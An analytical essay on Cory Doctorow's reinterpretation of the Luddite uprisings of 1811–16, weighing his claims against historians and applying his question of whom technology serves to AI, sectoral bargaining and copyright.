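# Cory Doctorow on the Luddites: who technology serves and whom it is used against

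## The Luddite uprisings and how Doctorow came to write about them

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in organised raids between 1811 and 1816. They belonged to three trades in three parts of the country and acted in the name of Ned Ludd, a fictional leader. Today "luddite" means someone who fears new technology, a usage the science fiction writer Cory Doctorow calls a libel. He describes the Luddites as labour activists who objected to what employers did with machines, and he thinks their history shows that the right question to ask about any technology, including AI, is whom it serves and whom it is used against.

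### Three trades and their machines

Luddism began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire and the neighbouring counties, who made stockings and lace on the stocking frame, a hand-worked knitting machine that William Lee had invented in 1589. Merchants known as hosiers sent work out to the villages and paid by the piece. The historian Adrian Randall (2006) writes in *Engines of Mischief* that most knitters rented their frames and owed the weekly rent even when they had nothing to knit. By 1811 piece rates were falling. Outsiders had bought up frames to rent out, which drew more people into the trade than it could support.

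Knitters also objected to stockings made on wide frames. A proper stocking came off the frame in one piece, without a seam, while a wide frame produced a flat sheet of knitting, from which workers cut stocking shapes and sewed them up the back. Knitters had put up with wide frames for years when hosiers used them for pantaloons, but they despised these "cut-ups" as shoddy goods that would ruin the trade's reputation. Kevin Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, describes another complaint, about "colts", workers who had not finished the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. The knitters believed that a charter from Charles II permitted only stockings of the proper kind and allowed the destruction of frames that made fraudulent ones.

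In the West Riding of Yorkshire most of the machine-breakers were croppers, who finished woollen cloth. After the rough nap of newly woven cloth was raised, they cut it level by hand, with shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds. Two machines threatened them. The gig mill raised the nap, and the shearing frame cut it, with much less skill from the worker and, according to Binfield, a worse result. A law from the reign of Edward VI had prohibited the gig mill, but Parliament repealed the old woollen regulations in 1809 after a campaign by the larger manufacturers. The croppers expected the shearing frame to abolish their trade, which was a simpler grievance than the knitters'.

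Around Manchester, Stockport and Bolton, the threatened workers were cotton weavers who worked on handlooms at home. Edmund Cartwright had invented a powered loom around 1787, but it worked badly. By 1811, however, a factory could weave coarse calico at a profit on steam-driven looms. The weavers, whose piece rates were already falling, expected these looms to end weaving at home. Binfield has found documents indicating that Luddites in the region also defended the spinning trade.

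All three trades were having a terrible few years. Britain was at war with Napoleon and blockading the ports he controlled. The United States objected to the blockade and closed its ports to British ships in 1809, so Yorkshire and Lancashire lost a major market. The harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor, and food prices rose as work became scarce.

Workers had few lawful ways to resist. According to the Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, the Combination Laws of 1800 banned trade unions, which did not gain full legal recognition until 1871. Workers organised anyway. Randall ranks the croppers among the most powerful provincial craft unions of the period, and the cotton weavers had managed a regional strike in 1808. But because unions were illegal, they could not easily sign contracts with employers or enforce them.

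### From Arnold to York

Early in 1811, knitters in Arnold, a village outside Nottingham, went into workshops and pulled the jack-wires out of frames that were making cut-ups, which stopped the frames without ruining them. On 11 March, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd gathered at Arnold and smashed fifty frames. More raids followed in nearby villages. Two weeks later a meeting of hosiers recommended a return to the old prices, and the summer passed quietly.

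The truce failed in the autumn, and the name Ned Ludd began to appear. According to the story that went round, Ludd was an apprentice knitter whose master told him to "square his needles", meaning to adjust his frame, and he flattened the frame with a hammer instead. Hosiers began to receive letters signed with his name. One went to a hosier at Bulwell, probably Edward Hollingworth, and on the night of 10 November raiders came to his house. Gunfire from inside killed one of them. The rest regrouped, forced their way in and broke his wide frames and furniture.

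Nobody knows exactly how many frames the Midlands Luddites destroyed. The Victorian Web, a reference site, puts the number at about a thousand between March 1811 and February 1812, at a cost of £6,000 to £10,000. In *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire framework knitters*, Matthew Roberts (2017) counts incidents instead because he thinks there is too little evidence to count individual frames. He finds 151 incidents in the two main waves of raids, all but 27 of them in Nottinghamshire. Some were arson attacks or threats that involved no machines.

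The government sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry to Nottingham, which the Home Secretary called the largest force ever needed against a local disturbance. Since 1788, frame-breakers had faced up to fourteen years' transportation (forced removal to a penal colony). *The Frame Breaking Act* of 20 March 1812 raised the penalty to death. Lord Byron spoke against the bill in the House of Lords, asking, "Is there not blood enough in your penal code?" The Act applied only to the hosiery and lace trades, so it did not cover shearing frames or power looms. Anyone who had a rented frame at home and failed to report an attack on it promptly also risked a fine and prison, a clause that directly affected the knitters. That month the Nottingham court sentenced five men to transportation, two for fourteen years and three for seven. Their offences predated the new Act, so the judges had to sentence them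 under the old one.

By then the raids had spread north. On 22 February 1812 about a hundred men with blackened faces broke the shearing frames in two workshops near Huddersfield. Small workshops were easy targets, and by early April most of their owners had dismantled their frames or lost them, so the main targets left were the big mills. On 9 April some three hundred people wrecked one at Horbury, near Wakefield, and did about £700 of damage.

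The Luddites next attacked Rawfolds Mill, on the night of 11 April (Randall puts it on the 12th), with guns, hammers and axes. Its owner, William Cartwright, had expected an attack and fortified the building with stone breastworks at the windows and soldiers inside every night. The Luddites failed to break down the doors under heavy fire and withdrew, leaving behind two dying men, John Booth and Samuel Hartley. After this defeat some of the croppers turned to murder. Shots fired at Cartwright on 18 April missed. Ten days later gunmen fatally wounded William Horsfall, who owned a mill at Marsden, as he rode home from Huddersfield market. The Yorkshire Almanac's *Luddites fatally wound the Marsden textile manufacturer William Horsfall* reprints *The Times*'s report of the trial. Horsfall had set up cannon at his mill and had allegedly said he would ride up to his saddle girths in Luddite blood.

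The largest crowds gathered in Lancashire and Cheshire, where attacks on looms merged with riots over food prices. On 14 April more than 3,000 people marched on Goodair's weaving factory at Stockport in daylight and destroyed the looms. At Middleton on 20 April the defenders of Burton's mill fatally wounded five attackers. The crowd came back the next day with armed miners and, unable to take the mill, destroyed Burton's house. On 24 April rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held some 170 steam looms. After that the army guarded the large mills too well for crowds to attack them. By the end of the month machine-breaking had mostly stopped in all three regions, though raids for guns and money continued through the summer.

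Estimates of that army's size depend on whether they include the local militia. Eric Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, gives 12,000 troops, more than Wellington took to fight the French in the Peninsula in 1808. Randall gives a similar total for the generals' commands, with 7,000 men around Manchester, 4,000 in the Midlands and nearly 2,000 in Yorkshire. With the local militia, his total rises to perhaps 35,000.

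In January 1813 a special court sat at York Castle to try accused Luddites from Yorkshire. The *Report of proceedings under Commissions of Oyer & Terminer and Gaol Delivery* covers the trials of sixty-four people. On 8 January the authorities hanged George Mellor, William Thorpe and Thomas Smith for Horsfall's murder. The next day eight croppers went on trial for the attack on Rawfolds, according to *The trial of the men accused of attacking Rawfolds Mill* (2013) on the Luddite Bicentenary website, which retells the uprisings day by day.

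Five of those eight were among the fifteen men whom the judge, Baron Thomson, condemned to death on 12 January. The same site reproduces his speech in *Baron Thomson passes sentence on the convicted Luddites* (2013). The other ten condemned men had robbed houses, some for guns and some for money. One of the ten, John Lumb, was instead transported for life after the jury recommended mercy. Six more men were sentenced to seven years' transportation for their part in swearing people to a secret oath. Thomson told one of them, John Baines, that the same act would have been a capital crime two days later, because Parliament had just raised the penalty. The remaining fourteen condemned men died outside York Castle on 16 January, as the Luddite Bicentenary (2015) records.

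York hanged seventeen men for murder, robbery and, in the Rawfolds case, beginning to demolish a mill. None was convicted under the Frame Breaking Act. That figure covers only one county. Courts elsewhere also tried Luddites, and Binfield notes that dozens of the accused went free at Lancaster in 1812. During the raids, the defenders of Hollingworth's house, Rawfolds and Burton's mill had killed at least eight attackers.

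Randall writes that historians agree the hangings ended Luddism as a serious threat. Frame-breaking broke out again in the Midlands in 1814 and in Leicestershire in the autumn of 1816. Scattered attacks continued into 1817, so some histories date the end of Luddism to that year.

### How the name became an insult

At first "Luddite" was just slang for the raiders, and the *Leeds Mercury* explained it to readers as a "cant term" in February 1812. But the idea that the Luddites were foolish about machinery is nearly as old as the name. When Baron Thomson sentenced the men at York, many of them croppers whose trade the shearing frame was about to end, he blamed their crimes on a belief that machines in the woollen trade hurt the workers, and added that "a grosser delusion never could be entertained".

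Later writers made this verdict the accepted view. Randall calls the picture of blind hostility to technology a product of "Victorian industrial triumphalism". Hobsbawm blames the middle-class economic writers of the nineteenth century, who wanted workers to stop resisting what they saw as economic truth, and the Fabian historians of trade unionism, who preferred peaceful negotiation and treated the early labour movement as blind reflex. He was also criticising his own colleagues, since a respected history published in 1950 still dismissed Luddism as a "pointless, frenzied, industrial Jacquerie" (a jacquerie is a peasant revolt). The historian Carl Griffin notes in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that "Luddite" is now shorthand for someone who unthinkingly refuses new technology or even the future.

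Binfield argues that anyone who uses "Luddism" outside its historical setting, whether as an insult or a rallying cry, shows ignorance of the particular conditions of those years. This is awkward for Doctorow, who wants to reclaim the word.

### Doctorow's texts on the Luddites

Doctorow is a campaigner on technology policy and the author of many books, including *Little Brother* and *Walkaway*. In 2022 he was a special consultant to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He is not a historian, and by his own account he became interested in the Luddites only at the end of 2021, when it became clear that "everything I thought I knew about the Luddites ...". He had come across the idea on the podcast *This Machine Kills*, which he credits in *Science fiction is a Luddite literature* (Doctorow, 2022), a post of 4 January on his blog, Pluralistic.

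The post announced a column of the same title, *Science Fiction is a Luddite Literature*, in the January 2022 issue of the science fiction magazine *Locus*. The column is Doctorow's first full statement of his argument and already asks whom a technology serves. It cites no historian. He told the story again in *You Are a Luddite*, his introduction to the anthology *Terraform* (2022). In both the post and the introduction he describes the Luddites as weavers, and in the introduction he writes that steam looms put thousands of them out of work. This fairly describes the fears in Lancashire, but it leaves out the croppers and the Nottinghamshire knitters, who started the uprisings and worked on a type of machine that was already more than two hundred years old.

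Several posts followed in 2023. The most substantial, *Brian Merchant's "Blood In the Machine"* (Pluralistic, 26 September), reviews a history of the Luddites by Merchant, a journalist who had earlier edited one of Doctorow's books. Merchant's book gave Doctorow a full-length history to draw on in later work. He applied the argument to AI in a lecture in December 2025 and in a book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, in June 2026. "Reverse centaur" is his term for a person who has to serve a machine that sets the pace and the task.

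## Were the Luddites against machines?

Doctorow thinks the Luddites were fighting over who would gain from the machines, not against the machines themselves. In the *Locus* column, he writes that smashing looms and stocking frames was their "tactic, not their goal", just as the Boston Tea Party was not a campaign against tea. By his account, the existing workers could have made far more cloth in far fewer hours, sold it much more cheaply and still earned good wages, because higher sales would have made up for the lower price. Instead, the factory owners employed fewer people for the same long hours at lower pay, and kept the savings.

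This is a claim about motives, and the Luddites left little written evidence to test it. Zachary Loeb points out in *Specters of Ludd* that they wrote no manifestos or books, and that mainly letters and snatches of song survive. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from what they broke, what they spared and what they had asked Parliament to do.

### From Hobsbawm to Merchant

Doctorow's reading of the Luddites is much older than his column. When a reader asked for a citation in the comments on the online version, another reader cited Hobsbawm's essay and E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963).

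Hobsbawm separates machine-breaking that expressed hostility to a machine from machine-breaking that put pressure on an employer, which he calls "collective bargaining by riot". The second kind suited workers who lived scattered across villages and had no strike fund. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham explained that most of the knitters at one local firm owned their frames, so they could hurt the firm just by stopping work. Most hosiers, though, controlled their knitters by renting frames to them, and the clerk thought that breaking those frames was perhaps the most effective way to coerce the hosiers. Strikebreakers also couldn't use a broken frame. Northumberland coalminers had used the same tactic in the 1740s. They are not thought to have objected to pit-head machinery, but they burned it and won a sizeable pay rise.

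Thompson wanted to rescue the "Luddite cropper", among others, from "the enormous condescension of posterity", but he conceded more than Doctorow does. He allowed that the Luddites' hostility to the new industrial order may have been backward-looking, and asked only that readers judge it by what the Luddites were living through. Gavin Mueller's *Breaking Things at Work* (2021) is more of a manifesto. Mueller finds Luddism in workers' struggles across several centuries and, according to Loeb, values the original Luddites for recognising machinery as something to fight over politically.

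Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* (2023) is a full-length history of the Luddites. In Doctorow's summary on Pluralistic, the factory owners are the lawbreakers. They ignored old laws that protected the trades, and Parliament refused to enforce those laws when workers sent petitions and delegations. The owners also took very young children from orphanages to work in the mills, where machines maimed and killed them. Several chapters cover the enslaved people in America who grew the cotton, and the last ones turn to the present and the Amazon warehouse workers whom Chris Smalls organised. Doctorow himself adds a comparison between Uber's unlicensed taxis and the mill owners' disregard for the law.

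Reviewers liked Merchant's book. Floreani (2023), in *Justice, death or revenge*, calls it a "rigorous exhumation" of the Luddites. Cleveland Review of Books' *A Real and Un-Automated Horse* highlights Merchant's description of the cloth workers as early "policy futurists", who looked for ways to introduce machines for everyone's benefit, such as taxing the machines. Doctorow calls it the definitive history, in a post that also advertises his joint book launch with Merchant the next evening.

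The failed petitions are well documented. Yorkshire croppers and West Country shearmen, who did the same work, campaigned together in Parliament from 1802 to 1806. Weavers also petitioned, once with supposedly more than 130,000 signatures, according to Griffin. Doctorow's account of the laws is weaker. He describes them as designed to phase in automation gradually and look after displaced workers. But they included a Tudor ban on the gig mill and a seven-year apprenticeship requirement, and neither of these set a timetable for new machines or provided for the people who lost work to them. After the laws were repealed in 1809, Yorkshire owners who used shearing frames were not breaking them.

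Child labour and slavery are good reasons to condemn the textile industry, but they are not evidence of what the Luddites wanted. Doctorow admitted in 2022 that there is little historical record of whether they thought about enslaved people abroad. Thompson complained about historians who ransacked this period for forerunners of later causes, and the same complaint could be made about Merchant's chapters on Amazon. But Thompson also thought the period's lost causes might offer insight into "social evils which we have yet to cure", which is close to Merchant's reason for writing.

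### Which machines they wanted gone

Doctorow is right about the Midlands, where the Luddites made their living on stocking frames and did not object to the machine itself. Hobsbawm says the raids there were not directed against new machinery at all. Griffin notes that the raiders at Hollingworth's house left his standard frames alone. A Luddite song reprinted in Rule's *The Labouring Classes in Early Industrial England, 1750-1850* (1986) limits Ludd's anger to wide frames and "those that old prices abate", meaning the frames of hosiers who had cut their rates.

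The Luddites did object to cheap goods. Doctorow writes that they "didn't mind the proliferation of cheap textiles", but cut-ups were cheap textiles, and the same song calls for "full fashioned work at the old fashioned price". Doctorow is also inconsistent about the quality of machine-made cloth. In his 2022 column he describes it as cheaper and often finer than earlier cloth, but in his 2023 review he calls it less durable and badly woven. The later description is more accurate for cut-up stockings and machine-cropped wool.

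The croppers are harder to fit into Doctorow's account. According to Rule, a gig mill let one man and two boys do work that had taken a man about a hundred hours in much less time, and a shearing frame cut the time needed to shear a piece of cloth by three quarters. When the Wiltshire shearmen burned mills and hayricks in 1802 to stop these machines from spreading, only a handful were running and hardly anyone had lost work. The shearmen and the Yorkshire croppers, who belonged to the same union, campaigned together to enforce the old ban on the gig mill. After the campaign failed and shearing frames arrived in Yorkshire, the croppers went straight to breaking them. Binfield's collection of Luddite writings also includes demands for a ban on labour-saving machinery.

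Rule reports that Malcolm Thomis, a historian impatient with Thompson's picture of the Luddites as revolutionaries, calls Yorkshire Luddism an anti-machine movement. Hobsbawm, who is far more sympathetic, also counts the shearmen's campaigns among the few serious attacks on new machines. In Lancashire, by contrast, Thomis thinks crowds attacked steam looms almost incidentally, in a general protest about low wages, high prices and unemployment.

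Hobsbawm's argument can be used to defend Doctorow. He argues that workers objected to whatever threatened their jobs and customary standard of life, which included freedom and dignity as well as wages, and that the threat was sometimes a machine. Lancashire rioters in 1778–80 spared spinning jennies with up to twenty-four spindles and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories.

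This probably describes the croppers' reasons well enough, but the bargain Doctorow thinks the owners should have struck required either selling more cloth or paying the croppers to work less. If a frame does the work in a quarter of the time, every cropper can keep his old hours only if four times as much cloth is sold. In 1811, with the American market closed, nobody was about to sell that much Yorkshire cloth, whoever owned the frames. The croppers wanted two particular machines gone. That doesn't mean they feared technology, but their dispute was about more than how to divide the proceeds.

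Binfield doubts that machinery was the main cause of the anger in any of the three regions. On this view, machines were just the easiest target. He points to how Luddism ended. The government lifted the wartime trade restrictions, food prices fell a little, employers made some concessions on wages and the use of machines, and soldiers and spies suppressed what remained of the movement.

### The killing of William Horsfall

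In his Pluralistic review, Doctorow writes, "The Luddites destroyed machines. The factory owners killed Luddites." The review mentions an owner who bought a cannon to use on workers. He sounds very much like Horsfall, the mill owner whom croppers shot in April 1812, but the review never names Horsfall.

According to Griffin, the croppers had resolved to kill the owners of the large mills, so his murder was not one man's private revenge. Luddites also threatened people who owned no machines. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* reproduces a notice from December 1811 that threatens death to anyone who informs on frame-breakers and to any constable whose enquiries hurt the cause. Someone seems to have acted on such a threat in at least one case. Bedfordshire Archives' *William Keeling, Huddersfield, to Samuel Whitbread II* summarises a letter of July 1812 about a parish clerk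 whom the Luddites accused of betraying them. They raided his house and shot him, and he was in a dangerous condition when Keeling wrote.

Doctorow's contrast is false as he states it, but an accurate version would still favour the Luddites, who lost far more lives than they took. He was also replying to someone who had accused the Luddites of "state violence", and on that point he has the stronger argument, because only the Luddites' opponents had troops and gallows.

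### Spinning machines and the weavers' good years

Another reader replied to the column by quoting Virginia Postrel's *The Fabric of Civilization*, a history of textiles. Postrel finds it ironic that hand weavers broke looms, because they owed their livelihoods to the earlier, far more disruptive machines that mechanised spinning.

She is right about cotton. Rule explains that spinning moved into the mills about half a generation before weaving did, so hand weavers were needed to use all the yarn. Weavers prospered briefly, which drew in so many newcomers that the trade soon had too much labour and lost its standing. The steam loom slowly completed the decline, but hand weavers of cotton were probably still the largest specialised group of manufacturing workers in the 1820s.

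This somewhat weakens the column's account, in which skilled textile workers lived comfortably until automation "upended everything". In cotton weaving, automation had produced the comfort, and overcrowding in the trade had begun to destroy it before many steam looms were running. Postrel's point does not apply to the other two trades, because the stocking frame was an old machine and the croppers' skill was older than the spinning mills.

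That weavers had done well out of the spinning mill is a weak argument against the Luddites, because it did not oblige them to accept being ruined by the loom. The spinning machines are more useful as an example of when workers put up with displacement. Rioters around Blackburn and Bolton burned the first jennies in the late 1760s, but Griffin writes that resistance soon faded because there was work in the fast-growing cotton industry for the people who would otherwise have lost it. That is close to the outcome Doctorow wishes the Luddites had been offered, but it depended on a boom, and 1811 was a slump year.

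### Whom the apprenticeship rules kept out

In his review, Doctorow describes the craft guilds as protecting the public from being cheated by judging the quality of machine-made cloth. The apprenticeship rules that the trades defended also determined who could work. Binfield writes that apprentices, workers who had never served an apprenticeship, and women typically operated the offending machines.

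According to Griffin, the wide frame let hosiers replace men with cheaper female labour. By the end of 1811 the Luddites were also breaking some standard frames because the knitters using them worked for reduced wages or were women. People who sent threatening letters to Lancashire cotton mills made the same complaint. The machine-breakers themselves were almost all men. Other textile workers had earlier tried to keep out newcomers. The silk weavers of Spitalfields in London rioted in 1736 against immigrants who worked below the going rate, and a few years later weavers in the West Country demanded that employers hire no outsiders.

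The rules had some justification. Employers often took on apprentices as cheap labour, far more than the trade could support as adults, and knitters had been breaking frames over this since at least 1710. Limiting apprentices protected children as well as wages. Men who could not legally unionise also had few other ways to keep up their pay. But the rules shut out women, migrants and anyone who had not served seven years, and Doctorow's description of the Luddites' aim as "broadly shared prosperity" leaves these people out. For a woman barred from the proper trade, work at a hosier's wide frame was an opportunity, though a badly paid one.

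### Whether machine-breaking bought time

Doctorow, citing Merchant, reports that automation came most slowly where the Luddites fought most fiercely, and that workers there enjoyed "the longest shared prosperity".

The best evidence for delay comes from Wiltshire, a decade before Ned Ludd. Historians differ on how long the shearmen there held off the machines. Rule, following Randall, puts it at around twenty years. Hobsbawm quotes an 1816 petition complaining that gig mills and shearing frames, unknown at Trowbridge during the war, were now increasing every day, which would make the delay closer to fourteen years. Griffin says only that owners did not adopt them for several years, except in the factories of the keenest innovators. In Somerset, riots in 1776 and 1781 kept spinning jennies out of general use until the end of the 1780s. The farm labourers who rioted in 1830 seem to have been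 the most effective machine-breakers, since threshing machines never returned on the old scale.

None of these people were Luddites. In the West Riding, where the Luddites fought about as fiercely as anywhere, they cleared most small workshops of frames, but the campaign collapsed within months. Hobsbawm concludes that even in the successful cases, the rioters' share of the credit cannot be determined, though they did take the initiative. He points out that a new machine was seldom an obvious bargain, and plenty of employers were glad of an excuse not to buy one.

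So machine-breaking could delay the adoption of machines locally, sometimes by a decade or more. There is much less evidence for the claim about prosperity. The farm labourers soon lost the wage rises they had won in 1830, even though the threshing machines did not return.

### Wages and cheap cloth

In 1816 the radical journalist William Cobbett defended machinery in a public letter to the Luddites. He argued that an employer who saved on wages would spend the money on wages somewhere else, and that total output would rise. Griffin, who recounts the letter, adds that by 1831 Cobbett had turned against threshing machines. According to Hobsbawm, the economist David Ricardo thought workers had good grounds for opposing new machines.

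Cobbett was right about total output. According to Rule, national income per head rose from £11 a year in 1780 to £28 in 1860. But consumption per head did not rise significantly before 1820, so anyone who gave up a trade in 1812 for the general good would have waited at least eight years for a significant improvement in consumption.

Historians have argued for decades over how much of the growth reached workers. Thompson compares Hobsbawm, a pessimist, with the economic historian T. S. Ashton, an optimist, and finds them closer than their reputations suggest. Both accept that real wages (wages measured by what they can buy) fell during the Napoleonic wars and just after. Ashton sees conditions improving from 1821, while Hobsbawm is unwilling to claim any marked general rise before the mid-1840s. In 1949 Ashton guessed that more workers shared in the gains than missed them. By 1954 he wrote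 that the majority had gained substantially, but Thompson could find no new evidence for the change.

Even Ashton made an exception for the hand-loom weavers, counting them among the poorly paid masses who spent almost everything they earned on bare necessities. So the optimists argue that most other people did better than the weavers.

Some of those other people gained from cheap cloth. Doctorow himself says the machines turned ready access to clothing from a luxury into something working people came to expect. Thompson counts domestic servants, the largest group of workers after farm labourers, among those whose food and dress improved slightly on average. He adds that hand weavers on the edge of starvation still thought themselves better than a "flunkey". National averages cannot show how the savings on a yard of cloth were split between its buyer and the mill owner, and they leave out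 the enslaved people who grew the cotton. Rule notes that for another generation after weaving moved into factories, "sweated" workers sewed the cheap cloth into clothes by hand.

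## The question: who a technology serves and whom it is used against

In a 2022 *Locus* column, Doctorow worded his question the way he still does. He wrote that Luddites and science fiction writers both ask not only what a technology does but also "who it does it for and who it does it ...".

Science fiction writers imagine the different ways people might live with an invention. Doctorow thinks the Luddites did the same with textile machines and then demanded a different outcome. One of his examples from fiction is Kip Russell, a Robert Heinlein hero who saves a friend's life on the Moon by improvising with duct tape. Doctorow calls Russell a Luddite because Russell puts his own welfare above the intentions of the company that made his spacesuit.

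The comparison is charming but not very exact. Many of the Luddites' recorded demands were to restore old prices and prohibitions, which took little imagination. Russell can also use his tape without anyone's permission, while a knitter who wanted the old rate needed the district's hosiers to pay it.

Doctorow has hardly changed the question since 2022. In *The Collective Intelligence Institute* (2023), he proposes it as the true definition of a Luddite. The subtitle of his September 2025 post, *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, has a shorter version that keeps "who it does it to" but omits the people who benefit. In *Errors, Not Hallucinations* (2026), a review of Doctorow's AI book, the software developer Mike Pennisi calls the full question the book's underlying thesis.

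### How the question works

Doctorow's examples follow roughly the same steps, though he never sets the question out as a method. He begins with what the machine does. A shearing frame, for example, crops a piece of cloth in a quarter of the time. Then he looks for other ways people could own and run it. He emphasizes this step most because he thinks those who profit from one arrangement like to present it as the only possible one. His December 2025 lecture, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, compares them to Margaret Thatcher, whose slogan "There is no alternative" he calls "a demand dressed up as an observation". In the lecture, Doctorow says Mark Zuckerberg wants people to believe that friends cannot talk online unless he listens in, and Tim Cook wants them to believe that a computer is reliable only if Apple can veto their software.

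Listing the alternatives shows who gains and who loses under each. In the 2023 post, Doctorow writes that facts alone cannot settle who ought to gain from automation, so people have to fight over the alternatives through "social contestation", which for him includes smashing looms and burning factories.

Asking who a technology serves and whom it is used against identifies the parties to a dispute but does not rank their claims. Cheap stockings, for example, helped a housemaid and hurt a knitter. Doctorow sides with workers because he already believes they should share in what machines produce. Someone who cared most about cheap clothes for the poor could ask the same question and side with the hosier.

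In the column, Doctorow applies the question to de-skilling, which means breaking skilled work into easy tasks so that workers are easier to replace and have less bargaining power. Labour economists have long complained that automation does this. Doctorow responds with the example of the CNC mill, a computer-controlled machine tool that lets someone with very little training do fine metalwork without a skilled machinist. He calls this democratising. In his view, a machine that makes skill unnecessary harms workers only when a few owners take most of the gains.

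This is right about a factory that buys the mill and sacks its machinists, but less convincing about a machinist who works alone and loses customers to hobbyists with mills of their own. The machinist is poorer, but the gain has gone to the hobbyists, not to a boss. Doctorow's rule doesn't account for this loss. He has since noticed a related problem in software. In *Personal computing* (2026), a post about people who get AI to write programs for them, he asks where the developers of free and open-source software will come from.

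### Ten weavers and a machine

An invented example, which ignores the cost of materials and the machine, shows what the question can reveal and why an answer can be hard to put into practice. Ten weavers each work 60 hours a week and together make 600 yards of cloth, which sells at 10 pence a yard. A new machine then doubles the cloth a weaver can make in an hour, and the price falls to 8 pence. The owner could run the machine in at least two ways.

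| Per week | Before the machine | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weavers | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Hours each | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Yards made | 600 | 800 | 600 |
| Price per yard (pence) | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Pay per weaver (pence) | 400 | 420 | 300 |
| Owner keeps (pence) | 2,000 | 2,200 | 3,300 |
| Labour cost per yard (pence) | 6.67 | 5.25 | 2.50 |

Under A, the weavers earn slightly more for two thirds of the hours, the owner keeps an extra 200 pence, and buyers get more cloth at a lower price. Doctorow thinks the mill owners should have struck this bargain, which depends on selling a third more cloth. Under B, five weavers lose their jobs and the other five work the same long week for less pay, while the owner keeps 1,300 pence more than before. Both columns use the same machine, so a reader couldn't tell A from B by a description of what the machine does.

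If one owner chooses A out of decency and a rival chooses B, the rival can cut the price to 6 pence and still keep 2,100 pence a week, more than before the machine came. If the first owner matches that price, he keeps only 600. At 5 pence he takes in 4,000 pence and owes 4,200 in wages, while the rival still makes 1,500. The first owner soon has to copy the rival or close, so neither goodwill nor a strong union at a single mill can keep A going.

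Suppose the weavers negotiate a rule for the whole trade that sets a rate of 5.25 pence a yard at every mill. An owner who employs five people to make 600 yards now pays them 3,150 pence and keeps 1,650. He saves nothing by having fewer people make the cloth, and he can't undercut other mills by paying less per yard. The weavers would also need a limit on hours to make sure all ten kept their jobs. The Nottinghamshire knitters wanted something similar when they tried to hold hosiers to the old prices.

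The rule hurts buyers, who never get cloth at 6 pence. The contract also does not bind mills abroad, so one could sell at that price and put all ten weavers out of work. The rule protects people already in the trade better than those trying to enter it, as the apprenticeship rules did.

### Sectoral bargaining and copyright

Doctorow wants a rule of this kind for workers threatened by AI, one that allows sectoral bargaining, in which all the workers in an industry negotiate one contract with all its employers. His model is the strike in which Hollywood's writers won terms from the studios. He says that the Taft-Hartley Act outlawed such bargaining for most American workers in the late 1940s, and he wants it back. This overstates the law a little, since employers can still agree to bargain together, as the studios do, though most don't want to.

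Many artists would prefer a new right under copyright law that would require AI companies to get permission before training a model on their work. In his lecture, Doctorow argues against this on two grounds. His legal argument is that current law permits each step of training. A company copies web pages, as a search engine does, and counts things in them, such as which words appear near which others. It then publishes the results as a model, which he regards as a collection of facts about the works. He thinks banning these steps would also hurt search engines, the Internet Archive and academic research.

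His economic argument does not depend on the legal one. Five publishers, four studios and three record labels dominate the market for creative work, so he expects them to rewrite their standard contracts to take any new right over AI training for themselves. He compares giving artists more copyright to giving a bullied child more lunch money. As evidence, he says that copyright and media companies' profits have grown since 1976, copyright steadily, while the share of income that reaches creative workers has fallen to its lowest level ever. The lecture gives no figures for this decline, which could have causes other than weak bargaining power.

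If we compare artists to the weavers, copyright gives each worker something to bargain with alone, while an industry-wide contract stops employers from playing workers off against each other, which is a good reason to prefer the contract. But the lecture also describes a copyright rule that did help artists, the right of musicians to take their recordings back from their labels. In 1999 a congressional aide slipped through an amendment that ended this right, and Congress reversed it after an outcry. Doctorow says the right decided whether some older musicians could pay their rent. It works because a label cannot make a musician sign it away in advance. A training right with the same protection would survive the lunch-money argument, though not his legal objections.

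He also praises the US Copyright Office for its position that only human work can have copyright. Anyone may copy a picture that a machine made without human creative input, so a studio that wants to own its films has to pay people to make them. Like the weavers' piece rate, this rule applies to every employer at once. He has continued to oppose wider copyright. Jacobin's *Is There Life After AI?* (2026), an interview from October, presents him as a critic of "copyright maximalism" who thinks workers can still shape what comes next.

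### Whether a machine can be separated from its owners

Everything so far assumes that a machine can stay the same while its social relations change: who owns it, who decides how it is used, and who gains or loses from it. Solove (2026), in *Cory Doctorow's The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, makes a similar assumption when he calls AI a tool that people control and use for their own aims.

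The political theorist Langdon Winner challenged this idea in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* Some of Winner's cases fit Doctorow's argument well. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick's reaper factory in Chicago installed moulding machines that made worse castings at a higher cost than the skilled moulders did. The company dropped them after three years, by which time they had helped break the moulders' union. The purchase makes sense only if we ask whom the machines served and whom they were used against.

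Other cases fit Doctorow's view less well. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that only large farms could afford, and Winner reports that the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Nobody plotted against small farmers, but the machine's size and price favoured big growers, and a change of owner would not have made it suit a small field. Winner also argues that a few technologies require a particular kind of authority whoever owns them. His clearest case is the atomic bomb, which needs a strict chain of command. Doctorow would find very few other arrangements for such a technology.

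In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble describes record-playback, a system in which a machinist made a part by hand while the tool recorded the movements. Industry instead chose a later rival, numerical control, in which programmers away from the shop floor wrote the instructions. Noble argues that managers favoured numerical control, the ancestor of CNC, partly because it took control away from machinists. Such a design can later serve other people, such as hobbyists who now use CNC mills at home. But Noble's account also shows that the struggle over a machine can start before anyone has built it, so asking how to use the finished machine comes too late to address that part of the struggle.

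### The dispute over a spellchecker

In February 2026 Doctorow had to defend his own use of an LLM, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text and code. In *Six years of Pluralistic*, a post for his blog's anniversary, he mentions that he checks each day's writing for typos with Ollama, a program that runs such models on his laptop. It catches three or four a day, and about half the errors it reports are not errors.

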